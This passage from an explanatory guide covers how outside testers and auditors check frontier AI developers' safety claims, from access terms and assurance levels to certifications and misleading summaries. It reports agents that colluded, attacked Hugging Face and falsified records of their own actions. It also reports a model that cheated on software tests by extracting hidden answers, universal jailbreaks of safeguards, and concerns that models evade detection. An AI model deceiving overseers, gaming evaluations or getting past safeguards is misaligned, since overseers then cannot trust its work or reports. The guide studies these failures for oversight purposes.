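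| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and outside connections | Access that continues after the contract |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials; access that continues after the contract |

The matrix supports developers' caution about letting outsiders change a model, since a hidden alteration could affect every later user. It gives them less reason to refuse more limited access. Ordinary prompts carry a medium risk of theft because a competitor can train a copy on the model's answers, but any customer could try this too. The high rating for getting past safeguards is also a poor reason to turn away a tester whom Pell has asked to attack them.

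These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Many of their examples come from ordinary cybercrime rather than from outside tests. In the closest example, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network. Google, which funded the paper, is a developer and has an interest in how much access outsiders get.

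The paper also lists ways to reduce the security risk, but some make the test less useful. A secure enclave, a protected computing environment, can let a tester work with the weights without copying them, though the tester may not be able to use its own software there. If Pell logs every session, it can spot theft, but it can also learn the tester's methods and prepare its next model for them. If the tester must destroy its data afterwards, nobody can recheck the result. Hardware security keys and passwords that expire automatically barely affect the test, so a developer that refuses access on security grounds should at least have offered these.

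Signatories of the EU Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". The Code does not define "sufficient", and RUSI's paper does not attempt to. A tester negotiating with Pell could still use the phrase to ask why a particular restriction is necessary.

### Time and publication

In a few days, a tester can run a prepared set of tasks but will have trouble pursuing anything unexpected. With several weeks, the tester could improve its prompts and investigate odd results, but Pell would have to delay the release or hand over an unfinished version. Pell could compromise by giving the tester an early version for a month and then two days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

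After the tests, the developer normally reads a draft of the report and may catch errors, since its staff know the model better than the tester does. The contract should specify what else the developer can do with the draft. If it can veto the whole report, it can keep a bad result from being published. If it can only remove confidential information, the tester can still publish the finding, but perhaps without the evidence that would persuade a sceptic. If it can only comment, the tester has full control over the report, but the developer will probably share less information.

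Some of METR's earlier contracts required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval, but it has moved away from giving companies this veto. According to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report in the four-company pilot, and the company then approved the non-public evidence that METR could publish. The companies could still redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR pointed out a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers also rely on METR's judgement of what they need to know.

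The publication date matters too. The drug company's purchasing manager can use an outside report published with the system card, but not one published six weeks after she signs a contract.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and the method in unusual detail.

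The parties agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the hacking exercise had contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It has described related behaviour during training from May and a compromise of its own systems that continued after 13 July, but METR could not examine either. METR also could not investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR thinks independent researchers would need deep access and perhaps weeks or months for a full investigation.

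The data METR received improved a great deal during the work. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit and began by providing about 80 selected transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and thought. METR asked for more and received about 200 others, along with the full contents of the agents' message board. On a second visit, METR tried to trace 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them and succeeded with only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

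OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that used the board. METR drew 100 messages at random and matched 99 to an agent in its enlarged collection, though six of the matches were less exact. It concluded that these agents had produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one miss in 100, the true share could be as low as just over 95%, at 95% confidence.

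METR did not learn until its third visit that agents had successfully falsified some records of their own actions, so a report written after the planned two days would have missed this. It found such falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. METR also found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the exercise was scored.

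### Using the model to investigate itself

The three investigators could not have read all the evidence themselves. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each had contained only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours per transcript. The three investigators, reading eight hours every day, would have needed about seven years to finish.

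They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, though this OpenAI model had itself taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. Nearly all the other agents ran on an internal research model, which METR could not question because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not use it either.

GPT-5.6 Sol made serious mistakes as an investigator. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. One agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make the deception clear. METR checked what it could by hand but could not rule out that the model had lied.

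TNW reported that Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was using "unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time". A competitor's model would have posed less risk of bias towards OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI would have had to give it access to unredacted transcripts, and the model might have made just as many ordinary errors. The findings that METR could count and check, such as the number of messages, deserve more trust than its accounts of why particular agents acted as they did.

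OpenAI supplied the computing through free API credits, which METR valued at about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. TNW points out that OpenAI made the tool, was the subject of the investigation and funded it. That is a fair description of the computing, but METR took no payment, and OpenAI gave the investigators much more data than it had first planned to.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed METR to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others. The two organizations exchanged drafts for over three weeks, and METR changed some of its emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR states at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

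METR admits in a footnote that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but readers might reasonably assume that people without that worry would have written a report with a harsher tone.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outsider can also check a claim by reviewing the developer's argument for it, without testing the model again. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. In the pilot review of October 2025, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents several times as a result. METR found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance.

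When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it again saw the unredacted text. It also saw a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and received answers to more than two dozen questions. To judge the redactions, it considered their scope, Anthropic's stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material was important.

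METR broadly agreed that the risk was low, according to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, a news aggregator. The summary lists two disagreements: Opus 4.6 might behave well because it recognises tests, and misbehaviour might have escaped detection. If the summary is accurate, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but doubted some of the evidence for it.

In May 2026 METR published its review of a different Anthropic document, the section on automated research in the February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the review drew partly on evidence from the Opus 4.6 review, including five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public sabotage report. METR found Anthropic's case inadequate in the original review. It wrote the updated review to cover changes that it expected Anthropic to make but that the company had not yet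 published.

METR recommends the original review because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. That version suits readers who want to know how well the company argues without outside help. The updated version is more useful to readers who rely on the revised claim, but they should check that Anthropic made the expected changes.

A reviewer who works this way can ask Anthropic's staff how they monitor internal use, but needs the logs to confirm the answer. The reviewer also starts from the developer's list of threats, and may overlook any that the developer left out. New tests of the model can reveal problems that nobody at the company has noticed.

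Outside reviews are not yet routine. Zvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not. The Opus 5.5 card's claim about misalignment relies on the August report.

### Making testers more independent

Rif Saurous of METR described "soft pressure" to California senators. METR refuses payment for risk assessments but still needs developers to give it access, so this pressure does not come from fees alone.

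Pooled funding would cost large developers little. Ten investigations a year on the scale of the Hugging Face one would use about $4 million in credits, plus salaries. Split among eight developers, the credits would cost $500,000 each, or 0.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws. Deciding who runs the pool is harder, because testers would have a reason to please its managers.

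Under **state assignment**, which California's advisers want the state to consider, officials would need to know the field well enough to match testers to models. The state would also have to act quickly. METR's team reached OpenAI 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and a slow appointment process could take longer. A developer may also share less with a tester it did not choose, so assignment would work poorly unless testers had a legal right of access.

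**Publication rights** are a central demand of the researchers and evaluators who signed September's letter on standards. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their conflicts of interest, Jefferson Public Radio reported. They also suggest that developers give several outside groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. Each added group would mean more people and passwords to protect. As long as testing is voluntary, some developers would refuse access rather than grant full editorial control.

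A narrower right would burden developers much less. It would always let testers publish the scope of their tests, the length and level of their access, the reason for each redaction, and the fact that a company had withdrawn. METR secured some of these terms from OpenAI. These disclosures don't require a developer to reveal how its model works, so a refusal would be hard to justify on security grounds.

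**Legal protection** would help researchers who test a model without the developer's invitation. A researcher who attacks a model's safeguards through an ordinary account may break the terms of use, and risks losing the account or being sued. Hurel and colleagues suggest liability waivers or "safe harbour" clauses, which protect research done in good faith. Developers would have to spend time distinguishing researchers from attackers posing as researchers, and strict vetting could exclude newcomers. Hurel and colleagues also propose that testers report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. That gives the developer time to fix a fault but may delay public disclosure.

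Uninvited testers can be blunter than METR because they don't depend on a developer's invitation. But a safe harbour would still leave them with only ordinary API access, so they could show that a safeguard fails but seldom find out why.

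## Carrying out an audit and reading a certificate

Pell, the invented developer, makes this promise in its safety framework: "We complete risk assessment before internal deployment." The promise matters because a dangerous model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. An auditor has to check whether Pell kept the promise during 2028, the first year Illinois requires an audit.

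### Fixing the claim and the criteria

The auditor and Pell first agree in writing which statements, models and dates the audit covers. A full year is better than a single day, because Pell could tidy its records for one day. The scope should include models that never went on sale. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the flagship product and overlooks research models, special versions made for customers, and internal tools with wider permissions.

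The next step is to set the criteria. Pell's promise is short, but people could disagree about what "complete", "risk assessment" and "internal deployment" mean. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe three ways to deal with such wording. A reviewer can grade each promise as it stands, which takes little effort but leaves much to interpretation. The company can break each promise into controls, meaning specific measures that are either in place or not. Or the company can define five levels of maturity for each process and set a target level, though Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

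With controls, Pell's promise might become:

- Internal deployment begins when anyone outside the team that trained a model can use it, or when the model can act on the company's systems.
- An assessment is complete when it covers every risk named in the framework and the responsible executive has signed it.
- The signature comes before the first use.
- The version that staff use is the version that Pell assessed.
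- Adding a tool or removing a filter requires a new assessment.

Both sides should settle these definitions before anyone opens the records. Otherwise, if the auditor finds an unassessed model, Pell can argue that twelve engineers trying it out for a week didn't count as a deployment. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and tests of success in advance, as scientists do.

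### Gathering the evidence

The auditor plans her work around the situations where a breach of this promise is most likely: the weeks before a launch, teams that are behind schedule, and models that changed late in training. She then asks for several kinds of evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four groups.

| Evidence | What the auditor asks Pell for | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
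| Structural | Safety framework, organisation chart, board minutes | Who has to approve a deployment, and whether the board heard about exceptions |
| Procedural | Written procedure, signed assessments, approval emails | Whether the process exists, and when somebody signed |
| Operational | Interviews, message threads, a walk through one deployment from start to finish | Whether staff follow the procedure when they are in a hurry |
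| Technical | Access logs, version identifiers, test results, permission to repeat tests | When people first used the model, and whether it was the assessed version |

Pell gives her a register of 40 internal deployments in 2028. She should not rely on it alone, because a team that skipped the assessment may also have failed to register its deployment. She builds a second list from access logs and computing records and looks for models that appear only on the second list.

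Suppose that Pell deployed four of the 40 models too early. (Pell and these numbers are invented.) If the auditor checks ten at random, she has a 30% chance of missing all four, and if she checks 20, the chance is still 5%. She could reasonably check all 40, but if a company made thousands of small updates, she would have to sample. Planning by risk helps when she samples. If all four early deployments were among the 12 that Pell made just before launches, and she checks ten of those 12, she is certain to find at least two.

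For each deployment she compares the date of the signature with the date of first use, and checks the document's edit history for signs of backdating. She repeats a few of the tests to see whether Pell ran them as described. She also talks to the researchers, who may not tell her everything. Homewood and colleagues write that researchers may fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or share rewards that give the whole team a reason to keep quiet. Private interviews and anonymous surveys help, as does a clear statement from management about what staff may disclose.

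### Exceptions, opinion and follow-up

Some findings are plainly breaches and others are not.

| What the auditor finds | Result under the agreed criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineers outside the training team began using a model on 12 May, and the executive signed on 14 May | Breach, even if the assessment found little risk |
| An executive approved early use because of an emergency | Breach, because the promise has no exception for emergencies |
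| The assessment was on time but did not cover a model evading oversight, a risk named in the framework | Breach, because the assessment was incomplete |
| Pell trained the model further and deployed the new version on the old assessment | Breach |
| The assessment was complete and on time, but its tests were too easy | No breach of this promise |
| Pell kept no access logs for one model | The auditor can't tell, and should write that in her report |

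The case of the easy tests shows the limit of this kind of audit. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the company's application of it are good enough for the risk. A reader who wants to know whether they are good enough needs an audit that included an adequacy review.

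The auditor then weighs the breaches together. One signature that came a day late for a minor model suggests a slip, while three early deployments that the same executive approved before launches suggest that Pell ignores the rule whenever it is inconvenient. Trying to hide a breach counts more heavily against Pell than the delay itself.

An AI auditor could use the four standard opinions from financial auditing. A clean opinion means that the auditor found the statements correct in all material respects. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a particular matter, an adverse opinion rejects the statements as a whole, and an auditor who couldn't get enough evidence gives no opinion. An auditor could give a clean opinion even though an absolute promise was broken. A single early deployment makes Pell's sentence untrue for 2028, but the auditor could judge it immaterial. She should therefore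 print the count, such as "two of 40 deployments preceded the assessment", and let readers decide how much it matters. If Pell refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think she should draw an adverse conclusion from the refusal.

Afterwards Pell fixes the causes and the auditor checks the repairs. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company decide before the review which releases or training runs it would delay after a bad finding, since it will be tempted to play down the finding once a launch is pending. The auditor's opinion also goes out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to name the model version and settings it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when these change materially.

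Companies can also buy a much weaker review under the same name. In the "minimalist" option that Homewood and colleagues describe, a large accounting firm reads high-level documents and grades the framework's promises as written. The company then announces that a review took place, delays nothing, and decides for itself when to have another. The firm would have little chance of discovering the 12 May deployment because it would never see the access logs. In the "comprehensive" option, accountants and domain experts carry out a review every year using all four kinds of evidence and a detailed list of controls, and the company publishes a summary report. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage the minimalist option, or one between the two, for their first review.

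### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state an AI Assurance Level (AAL), so that readers know how hard the auditor looked.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What she cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an API, with filters on and off; selected documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
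| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some of the model's workings; samples of logs and computing records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; practice that differs from policy in the areas she examined | Problems outside her sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
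| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor of Pell's promise would read the documents for one model, interview a few key people and mostly accept Pell's written statements without checking them. At AAL-2, she would compare signatures with samples of access logs. Even then, she would miss a model that Pell had kept out of both the register and the logs it handed over, and she would probably need AAL-3 access to find it.

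The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front. It suggests that this group could be defined as companies that in the past year have produced a system within three months of the state of the art. It does not say who should have to reach the two highest levels, which were not yet feasible in January 2026. It estimates that with early investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but it describes both dates as uncertain.

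AAL-1 was also the highest level reached in practice at that time. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level, though they concede that some other fields would not call such work an audit. They expected AAL-2 to become possible in the first half of 2026. METR's later stay at Anthropic, from August to October, came closer to AAL-2 in length and access to internal data, but METR was measuring the pace of research, not checking whether Anthropic had followed its framework.

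Audits cost more at higher levels. The paper's very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the levels above. For a company at the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue, so cost alone is a weak excuse for a large developer to stop at AAL-1. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI and would benefit from more demand, so its recommendations deserve some caution. Its descriptions of what each level would miss are more persuasive, because they limit what those organisations can claim for their work.

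### What a clean report is worth

How much a clean report should reassure a reader depends mostly on how many breaches auditors catch. Nobody knows the real rates for frontier developers, so this example uses invented numbers. Of 100 developers, 20 are in breach of their frameworks and 80 comply. Auditors wrongly flag 5% of the compliant developers, or four, and correctly give the other 76 a clean report.

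If audits catch half of the breaches, ten developers in breach also receive a clean report. There are then 86 clean reports, and ten of them are wrong, so a developer with a clean report still has an 11.6% chance of being in breach. If audits catch 90% of breaches, only two of 78 clean reports are wrong, and the chance is 2.6%. In general, with a share b of developers in breach, a share d of breaches caught and a share f of compliant developers wrongly flagged:

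chance of breach after a clean report = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The share in breach to begin with also matters a great deal. The table keeps the wrongly flagged share at 5%.

| Developers in breach before the audit | Chance after a clean report if audits catch 50% | If audits catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 34.5% | 9.5% |

A developer's freedom to choose its auditor can remove most of an audit's benefit. In the earlier example, Pell's choice among three auditors cut the chance that the public would hear of a weakness from 60% to about 22%. If audits caught only 22% of breaches, a clean report would leave a 17% chance of breach, compared with 20% with no audit.

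Unfavourable reports can be wrong too. When audits catch half of the breaches, auditors flag 14 developers, four of which have done nothing wrong. This is a good reason to let developers correct factual errors in a draft, as long as the auditor records the changes they request. Readers who compare papers on this subject should also check the terminology, because Homewood and colleagues use "false positive" for a verdict that wrongly clears a developer, whereas in medicine it means a false alarm.

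### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

A buyer is much more likely to see ISO/IEC 42001 named on a developer's website than an audit of the developer's safety claims. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. According to its publisher, IEC (2023), it sets requirements for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving such a system. It leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the organisation. Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

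In a SOC 2 report, accountants assess a service's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but a report need not cover all five. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period.

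Most companies show their SOC 2 reports only to customers, but METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) is public and makes a useful example. It covers METR's own platform for running evaluations. METR's managers described the platform, selected the security criteria, listed the controls and asserted that the controls were suitably designed. The auditor, Insight Assurance, examined the description and the design of the controls and gave a clean opinion.

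A careful reader can find the limits of that opinion in a few minutes. It covers one platform and leaves out developers' test environments. It applies to 1 August 2025, although the auditor signed it on 16 December. Amazon hosts the platform, and the auditor assumed that Amazon's controls were suitable without examining them. Because the report is Type 1, the auditor did not test whether the controls worked in practice, and the opinion holds only "if its controls operated effectively". The auditor restricts the report to METR, its users, business partners, regulators and similar readers who understand these limits.

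Several frontier developers hold one or both documents:

- **Anthropic.** Anthropic (2025) announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January of that year. Schellman Compliance issued it, and a national accreditation board had approved Schellman as a certifier. Outsiders can find an entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025).
- **Google.** Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app have ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, announced the company's first certification under the standard.
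- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for its consumer and business products and models. It also lists a SOC 2 Type 2 examination of its API and its business versions of ChatGPT, and customers can ask OpenAI for the report.
- **xAI.** On its help page, xAI's *Security*, the company describes itself as SOC 2 Type 2 compliant and offers details to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) it cites ISO/IEC 42001 as a reference, which is different from holding a certificate.

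Badges can mislead. OpenAI displays a Cloud Security Alliance badge in the same row as its ISO and SOC 2 badges. It writes that the Alliance's registry has "evaluated" its products, but the badge is labeled "Self-Assessment".

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 certification nor a SOC 2 examination establishes whether a model is safe. Anthropic writes that its certificate gives independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and it lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the elements. But the certificate covers the company's procedures, and the certifier did not decide whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-2 threshold. A SOC 2 auditor would not decide that either, since the examination deals with matters such as access rights, encryption and the handling of customers' data. An audit's scope may also exclude the dangerous activity. OpenAI's SOC 2 examination covers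 services for customers, but its agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal hacking exercise.

These documents are still useful. The drug company's purchasing manager will send confidential research to whichever model she chooses, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report that covers confidentiality addresses one of her most pressing concerns. Good security also makes a model harder to steal. She should ask for the report itself and check which product, dates and criteria it covers and what exceptions it lists. She needs other evidence for the biological claim.

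### Passing against one's own framework

A developer writes the framework that its auditor checks it against, and can change it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. An auditor checking compliance in January would have had to test the old pledge, and one in March could not have faulted Anthropic for abandoning it, but both could have written "complies with its framework". A reader therefore needs to know which version the auditor used, and an annual report should list every change made to the framework during the year.

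Defenders of these audits can fairly reply that the framework is public, so anyone can judge whether its promises are strong. Finding out whether the company keeps them requires inside access, which an auditor has. An audit also exposes vague promises if the auditor has to report which ones she could not test, as Homewood and colleagues suggest. They would have companies replace optional wording with conditions. For example, Pell would state which test result obliges it to consult experts, instead of writing that it "may" consult them.

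That reply works for readers who compare frameworks closely, but few do. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors assess a company against its own policies, regulations, international standards and industry best practice together. They acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists for frontier AI. Until one does, auditors could at least give separate conclusions on whether the developer kept its promises and whether those promises were good enough. The second conclusion would involve more judgement, and auditors would sometimes disagree about it, but a favourable first conclusion on its own can hide the fact that a framework requires almost nothing.

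### A profession that hardly exists

In a July 2026 article reprinted by The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski, who run a company that sells AI assurance, complained that Illinois had required an audit from a profession that does not exist. They pointed out that the act provides for no licence, registry or board to admit or discipline auditors. California has since passed a law providing for a registry and for the suspension of approved auditors, but neither is operating yet.

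The skills needed for an audit exist, but seldom in one firm. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms high on compliance reviews and handling secrets but low on AI expertise. They rate testers such as METR and Apollo Research high on AI expertise but low on compliance reviews. The Malackowskis add that many testers have research relationships with the developers, and claim that the Illinois act forbids this. Their claim is too broad, because the act forbids shared financial interests, which a research partnership need not involve.

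Both papers recommend a joint team, but this can leave it unclear which partner is responsible for what. If the accountants check the date on Pell's assessment and the testers check the quality of its experiments, each may assume that the other checked whether the assessed model was the deployed one. Brundage and colleagues would make a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, and think it may be right to require that person's signature.

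They also propose accreditation in tiers, with extra qualifications in fields such as biosecurity, and suggest training academic researchers to fill the gaps. They want a body to discipline auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed US companies. It would set standards, inspect audits, withdraw accreditation and fine offenders. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If two competent teams often reached different opinions about the same company, readers would know not to rely much on a single clean opinion.

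The history the Malackowskis give suggests that compulsory audits need not wait for all this, though sceptics could fairly conclude that they should. In their examples, people began by measuring something, such as the quality of grain or the safety of electrical goods, and a profession formed around the work. Early audits will be uneven, however. Illinois's first auditors would do better to report narrow findings at a stated assurance level, because an inexperienced auditor can do more harm by giving a confident clean opinion.

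Auditors also need to know what they may be sued for. An auditor who earns $1 million from an audit could face claims many times larger if the model later causes a disaster, or if the developer blames the audit report for a fall in its share price. She may reasonably refuse the riskiest developers, which most need auditing. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour a "safe harbour" that protects auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but they warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for the harm. Legislators could avoid much of that gap by protecting auditors only from the developer's claims, which would make it easier to publish bad news. Auditors would still be liable to people who relied on a careless clean opinion, because that liability is one of the few penalties for giving one.

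## Summarising the results and relying on the summary

The drug company's purchasing manager will probably never read an auditor's report, and she may not read a whole system card either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) runs to 79 pages, and she might be comparing five models. Confidentiality also limits what she can read. OpenAI describes its account of the safeguards as a public summary of an internal report that contains details that could help attackers. She may also misread a result that she does see, for example by taking a "time horizon" of 11 hours to be the time a model can work unattended. She therefore relies on a summary, and what she learns depends on what its author chooses to include.

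### Layers of summary

A result may pass through several summaries before it reaches her, and each author may work from the previous summary instead of the original.

| Layer | Usual author | What tends to go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary of a system card | Developer | Outsiders' reservations and bad results |
| Launch page | Developer | The conditions of each test |
| "High-level summary" of an Illinois audit | Developer | Exceptions, and what the auditor could not check |
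| Information for downstream providers | Developer | The evidence behind a stated limit, and uses the developer did not foresee |
| Index score | Researchers | Which disclosures earned the points |
| Press report | Journalist | Margins of error, and some conditions |
| Machine-written digest | Language model | Qualifying words, and limits on what the study covered |

At the front of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists the six most important things to know. The fifth is that it tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release, with help from outside testers. More than 70 pages later, OpenAI reports that UK AISI found "universal jailbreaks" for hacking in every round of its tests. These methods get past the safeguards on many different requests without a redesign. UK AISI often developed them within hours and expected further testing to turn up similar ones, although OpenAI had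 worked to fix those UK AISI reported. Someone who reads only the front of the card would not learn about these jailbreaks.

The Illinois audit summary could have the same weakness. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's note written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, the internal controls, the audit staff and their conflicts of interest, and the methods. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version with a "high-level summary". Pell might write, "An independent auditor found that Pell substantially complied with the law in 2028," which could be true even if the auditor had listed four models that Pell deployed too early and one with no access logs. Because the required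 signature is on the report, it doesn't show that the auditor approved the summary.

Lawyers' summaries of this law also have gaps. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) mentions the public summary and says that the state can request a copy of the report. It leaves out the redacted report that the developer must also publish, which Latham & Watkins mention. A buyer who read only Crowell & Moring's note wouldn't know to look for the one document that could show her what Pell's summary omitted.

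### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR gives a model software tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The resulting "50% time horizon" therefore measures human work, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

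GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests, and in another it dug out hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
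| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Citing "11.3 hours" as the basis for the judgment therefore misrepresents both the number and the evidence METR used.

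In its system card, OpenAI labels its account "OpenAI's summary", links to METR's post and reports that METR did not consider the measurement robust. It omits the three estimates. This is defensible, because people might have quoted the numbers without mentioning that METR had rejected them, but it also hides how far apart they were. OpenAI adds that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. It presents this as its own belief, though a hurried reader could attribute it to METR.

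OpenAI also omits METR's main warning. METR wrote that if future models misbehaved much less, it could become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI does not mention that its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, either. METR says this review concerned confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

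The press coverage varied in completeness and accuracy. R&D World reported all three estimates and METR's rejection of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports the rejection but omits the 71-hour estimate, the intervals and OpenAI's approval of the text. It also calls Sol's cheating rate the highest among "all publicly tested models", but METR had compared only public models it had evaluated with one particular set-up. Enterprise DNA, a training company, wrote that the 270-hour figure applied if "some undetected cheating counted as success". METR had detected the cheating and counted it as success to see what difference it made.

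A short account can still be good. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a scale that reads 130 pounds when a person is barefoot and over 3,000 pounds when they wear boots, which is a reason to doubt the scale. Readers who remember only this comparison will have understood METR's main point.

### ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense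 long conversations.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes these results, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

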